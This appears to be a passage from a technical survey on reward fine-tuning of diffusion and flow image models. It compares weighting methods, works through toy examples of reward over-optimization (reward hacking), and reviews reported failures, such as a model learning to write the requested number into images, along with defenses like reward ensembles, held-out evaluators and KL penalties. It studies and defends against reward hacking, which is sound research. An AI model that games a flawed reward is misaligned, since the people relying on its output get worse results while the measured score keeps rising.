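| Method | Weight on the sample's error | Pull toward lagged model | Pull toward pretrained model |
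|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Weighted Matching | $A$ | constant | none |
| DiffusionNFT | $\beta A$ | $\beta(\beta-A)$ | none |
| AdvantageFlow | $A$ | $1.1$ or $1-A$ | 0.001 |
| FlowAWR | $A$ | $1-A$ | none |
| SIFR | $A$ | adjusted during training | none |

For DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR, the coefficients in each row add up to a positive constant, so the loss is convex whatever the advantage.

AdvantageFlow measures errors in the predicted clean image instead of the velocity. In runs of up to 35 GPU hours on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached DiffusionNFT's best PickScore in half the time. A constant pull of 1.1 worked slightly better than $1-A$, so the strength of the pull doesn't need to depend on the advantage. On text accuracy, AdvantageFlow reached twice DiffusionNFT's reward at $\beta=1$, but the two performed similarly at $\beta=0.1$, the setting Zheng and colleagues chose for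 that task. Kveton and colleagues used four images per prompt in most runs, a sixth of the original number.

SIFR limits how far the velocity may move from the lagged model. It strengthens the pull toward the lagged model when the limit is exceeded and weakens it otherwise. On the image model FLUX.2 Klein, this gave a higher final reward than any of five fixed strengths. On Cosmos 3 Super, a 64-billion-parameter image model, SIFR passed DiffusionNFT's PickScore plateau in about a quarter of the rounds and kept improving. DiffusionNFT also trained without collapsing on Cosmos 3 Super, so it isn't unstable on every new model.

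We can learn little about diversity from these comparisons. *ReNFT* (2026) warns that when a narrow group of samples gets most of the high rewards, DiffusionNFT's training on its own samples concentrates the model's output further on that group.

### What follows for positive weights

The force on the velocity under a positive weight $w$ with average 1 is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,u\mid x_t)+\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]\,e.$$

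The gap $e$ now has an average coefficient of 1, compared with zero for centered weights. Each round of positive weighting therefore includes a full round of ordinary training on the model's own output, which accumulates the errors described earlier.

*SIFR* comes closest to a direct comparison. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, training with signed weights was stable with a pull toward the lagged model and collapsed without it. Replacing every negative advantage with zero led to collapse with or without the pull. The gap would explain why the pull didn't help in that case, because the lagged model follows the trained one and so only slows the drift.

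Keeping the trained model close to a fixed one may work better, as it did in Fan and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3, so positive weights don't always lead to collapse.

A developer can also remove most of the gap's effect by dividing the weights by their average, subtracting 1, and adding a pull of strength 1 toward the old velocity. If the old model is accurate, this keeps the same target as positive weighting. Fu and colleagues center exponential weights this way, but their version of the pull also drops the division by the average weight at each noisy point.

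Three papers, with some overlap in authors, report collapse under positive weights alone. Only Wan and colleagues provide the explanation based on $e$ and the test that separates the effect of the lagged target from that of older samples. Language models fit the explanation, since they sample from exactly the probabilities they compute, so they have no such gap, and Zheng and colleagues note that training on good samples alone remains a strong baseline for them. Changing the number of sampling steps would test the explanation more directly on images. If coarse steps cause much of the gap, training on positive weights alone should last longer before collapsing when the sampler takes 100 steps instead of ten.

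## What happens when the reward is wrong?

A perfect training algorithm reaches the distribution that the reward defines, so errors in the reward appear in the output. An error unrelated to quality reduces how much fine-tuning improves quality. If the error grows with the reward, or is occasionally very large, the output can become worse than before fine-tuning while the measured reward keeps rising. This is called reward over-optimization or reward hacking, and it is common in image and video models.

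### Independent error

Suppose the measured reward is $r=V+X$, where the true quality $V$ and the error $X$ are independent standard normal variables under the pretrained model. The weight $\exp(br)$ is the product of $\exp(bV)$ and $\exp(bX)$, so weighting the samples raises the means of $V$ and $X$ by $b$ each. The mean measured reward rises by $2b$ but mean quality rises by only $b$, so half of the measured gain is error.

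The KL divergence from the pretrained model is $b^2/2$ for each part, or $b^2$ in total. At the same divergence, an error-free reward would raise quality by $\sqrt2\,b$, so the error eliminates 29% of the possible improvement. Quality still increases with $b$, so this kind of error never makes further training harmful.

### Error that grows with the reward

Let $x$ be the color saturation of an image, with a standard normal distribution under the pretrained model. Suppose people like images slightly more saturated than average, so true quality is $V(x)=-(x-1)^2/2$. A reward model trained on typical images may learn only the upward slope near $x=0$, giving the reward $r(x)=x$. This reward is nearly right for typical images but badly wrong for very saturated ones.

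Each perfect round with weight $\exp(x)$ raises the mean saturation by 1. Average quality starts at −1, rises to −0.5 after one round, returns to −1 after two and falls to −2.5 after three. The measured reward rises by the same amount every round, so it doesn't reveal the decline in quality.

Filtering can pass the best point even sooner. If a round keeps the top fraction $f$ of the samples, the density of every kept sample rises by a factor of $1/f$, so the KL divergence from the previous model is $\ln(1/f)$. After $N$ perfect rounds, only the top $f^N$ of the pretrained distribution remains, and the divergence from the start is $N\ln(1/f)$. Five rounds that keep the top 10%, as in the 0/1 version that Black and colleagues tested, give about 11.5 nats. Five rounds that keep the best of four samples give only 5.9 nats, because they are equivalent to keeping the best of 1,024 once.

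The table shows the effect of keeping the top 10% in both examples, assuming perfect learning.

| Rounds | KL from start (nats) | Independent error: reward | Independent error: quality | Saturation: reward | Saturation: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 | −1.43 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 6.33 | 3.17 | 4.48 | −6.07 |

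In the saturation example, the first round helps and the second leaves the model worse than the pretrained one.

### Heavy-tailed error

An error in the reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty may give no protection against such errors. For any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

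Such a model very rarely produces samples that are extremely overrated. Suppose the reward's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. Raising the share of samples with error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. Raising the share with error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Almost all samples stay as they were in both cases, so average quality hardly changes. If the error were standard normal, raising its mean by 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

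Exponential weights fail in this case because the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ is infinite at every temperature, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist. In a finite batch, the most overrated sample tends to get nearly all the weight.

Filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the reward is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept samples returns to its original value as the threshold rises. A bounded error can have a similar effect over a few rounds. Suppose quality is standard normal and a random 1% of images contain a glitch that adds 10 to the reward. Keeping the top 10% raises average quality to 1.62, but 10% of the remaining images now have the glitch. A second round keeps only the images with the glitch, which returns average quality to 0.

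If the reward's error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, stricter filtering keeps raising average quality, provided that quality has no upper limit. This can fail when the error depends on quality, even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error varies only for middling samples, with quality between −1 and 1. Only these samples can get extreme scores by luck, so a very strict filter selects mostly them.

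It is unclear how often real rewards have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used one reward model to score 16,000 responses from a language model, and the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. They suggest that over-optimization in language models comes from error that depends on quality, as in the saturation example. Image reward models may differ, but rewards limited to a fixed range, such as GenEval scores, can't have heavy tails in the strict sense.

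### Early cases on image models

Black and colleagues show two failures of DDPO. When they rewarded large JPEG files, the diffusion model eventually generated only high-frequency noise. When they rewarded images for showing a requested number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model, the diffusion model learned to write the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. The team chose by hand the last checkpoint before deterioration to produce the samples they displayed.

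Some changes were less obviously wrong. Training on predicted aesthetic ratings turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, so the reward favored art over good photographs. Training on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" made nearly all images look more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that the vision-language model may recognize cartoons more easily, or that animals doing human activities appear more often in cartoons than in photographs.

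The second explanation requires no scoring error. Suppose 20% of a model's images are cartoons and the rest are photographs, and half of the cartoons but only 10% of the photographs show the requested activity. Keeping only the images that show the activity raises the share of cartoons to 56%. The reward scores the activity accurately but doesn't account for the user's wish for a photograph.

Other methods had similar problems. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) followed the gradient of the aesthetic predictor. Images improved at first and then collapsed to very similar, high-scoring ones. The side effects depend on the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that training on HPSv2, a predictor of human preference, oversaturated images, while training on UnifiedReward, another reward model, made them unnaturally dark.

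### Higher rewards, worse results

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *GARDO* using rewards that they left out of training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the Flow-GRPO algorithm and no KL penalty. In 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while HPSv3, a preference predictor, fell from 9.70 to 6.73 and diversity fell from 21.8 to 15.6. Training on text accuracy raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52.

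This evidence suggests that weighted denoising is no safer. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* compares the diversity of 64 images per prompt at a GenEval score of about 0.95. Diversity was 0.302 for the pretrained model, 0.155 for Flow-GRPO, 0.109 for DiffusionNFT and 0.095 for Advantage Weighted Matching. These figures come from one checkpoint per method, so the ranking is tentative, but all three fine-tuned models lost about half their diversity or more. GenEval scores each image separately, so it can't detect when a model keeps generating nearly the same picture.

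People have also preferred models with lower rewards. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video model for 256 iterations. In double-blind votes, people preferred the original model's videos to those from two policy gradient methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, although the fine-tuned models had higher rewards. But policy gradients didn't always make videos worse. The paper's main table compares each model with the team's own method in eight settings, and DanceGRPO lost to that method by more than the original model did in only one of them.

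Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found the same pattern with FLUX.2-dev, a strong open image model. They trained it on a single preference reward, either PickScore or their own reward model, which had learned from about five million human votes. Both rewards kept rising while actual quality leveled off and then declined, so a large set of human votes was not enough by itself to prevent the problem.

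A rising reward can still reflect real improvement. *Z-Reward* (2026) reports that people in a blind evaluation preferred the fine-tuned model overall. The outcome may also depend on whose preferences the reward represents. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collected 7,650 pairwise comparisons and found that optimizing for generic reward models harmed perceived quality, while optimizing for a particular user's taste generally improved it.

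### Combining several rewards

Researchers have tried most of the common defenses against reward errors on diffusion models, though mainly with policy gradients, reward gradients or signed weights. Training with only positive weights requires these defenses too, because errors in the reward carry over into the target distribution that the model learns to match.

Averaging rewards helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the independent-error example, averaging four rewards whose errors are uncorrelated reduces the error's share of the measured gain from 50% to 20%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the share falls only to 38%. Reward models trained on similar human ratings may well share errors.

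Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that training on GenEval alone often produced images with the right objects but simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding a preference reward made the scenes richer and delayed the problem, but it could still return with long training. Extra rewards also slowed progress on GenEval. After 300 iterations, the model scored 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.92 when trained on three rewards.

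Ban and colleagues combine a preference reward with checklists. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what the prompt requested and, for strict prompts, whether it avoids unwanted additions. Separate detectors check for known exploits, such as garbled text or excessive realism in a requested cartoon. If a detector finds one, the training code sets any positive preference reward for that image to zero. Images get no bonus for avoiding an exploit, so the detector doesn't become another target to maximize.

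In blind votes on the Arena website, this raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 69 points, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. Voters on the same site had supplied the training data, so the result may not fully carry over to other users. The detectors also cover only the exploits the team had already noticed.

### Held-out evaluators and early stopping

A held-out evaluator scores the samples but is not used in training. If its error is independent of both quality and the training reward's error, its average score rises by exactly the true gain in quality. In the independent-error example, the training reward rises by $2b$ and the held-out reward by $b$. But in the saturation example, a held-out evaluator that also prefers ever more saturated images would not reveal the problem.

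The natural use of such an evaluator is to decide when to stop training. When Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and tracked predicted aesthetic ratings, the ratings for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. *EasyTune* (2026), on diffusion models that generate human motion, recommends stopping when performance on a validation set has converged. In one of its failures, a figure asked to lift a foot a single time kept lifting it. Liang and colleagues also consider early stopping necessary, even when training with several rewards.

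Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't change what the reward favors. It works in the saturation example because the first round improves quality. If a reward favors an artifact from the start, stopping at any point gives a model no better than the pretrained one.

### Penalties for leaving familiar territory

A KL penalty relies on the reward being most accurate near the pretrained model. *PRDP* (2024) found that DDPO without a penalty generated similar images for every prompt when trained on an aesthetic score that doesn't depend on the prompt, while its own method, which uses a KL penalty, kept images matched to their prompts.

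Papers disagree about whether the penalty does more than slow training. Liang and colleagues saw similar shortcuts with and without it once the runs had reached similar rewards. However, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* reports a benefit at equal reward. For RAM, an advantage-weighted denoising method, raising the penalty's strength from 2 to 5 increased diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 at a text accuracy of 0.96, but training took twice as long. On GenEval, the strongest penalty tested kept the model from reaching a score of 0.95.

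The same paper adds a reward for each image's average distance from the model's other images, minus its average distance from pretrained images. At a GenEval score of 0.95, this raised diversity to 0.200, compared with 0.184 for the best run with only the KL penalty.

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It ranks each batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then penalizes the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks unusually high compared with the other two models. It also periodically resets the reference model to the current one and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table compares GARDO with an ordinary KL penalty after equal numbers of steps.

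| Training reward | Method | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pretrained model | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text accuracy | No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text accuracy | KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
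| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO kept nearly all the trained reward and avoided most of the damage, although HPSv3 still fell on GenEval. On text accuracy, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 when training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps. Disagreement between reward models also can't reveal an error they share.

Another warning sign, used in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), is how much the reward changes when the image changes slightly. This sensitivity correlated negatively with human preference (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). The method therefore trains on the lowest reward found among slightly changed versions of each image, so a high score that depends on fine details counts for less.

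Ye and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty becomes unreliable when it is needed, because it is computed at noisy states that the new model visits, where the pretrained network may have had little training. In one run with a strong penalty, the measured divergence stayed stable while noise textures appeared in the videos. Their alternative adds an ordinary denoising loss on real videos or on samples the pretrained model generated beforehand. Voters preferred the result to the original model in all eight settings, by margins of 4 to 23 percentage points.

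### Refreshing the human labels

New human ratings could correct the reward on the kinds of images the fine-tuned model now generates. *HPSv3++* (2026) notes that DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and similar methods use a frozen reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the generator's images move away from those the reward model was trained on. In the saturation example, ratings of very saturated images would show that quality falls beyond $x=1$.

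Retraining the reward on ratings of the latest samples is the defense with the least direct evidence. Ban and colleagues used recent votes on images from more than 100 models, but their reward still needed checklists and detectors. A direct test would fine-tune the same model twice, once with a frozen reward and once with a retrained one, and have new raters compare the results.
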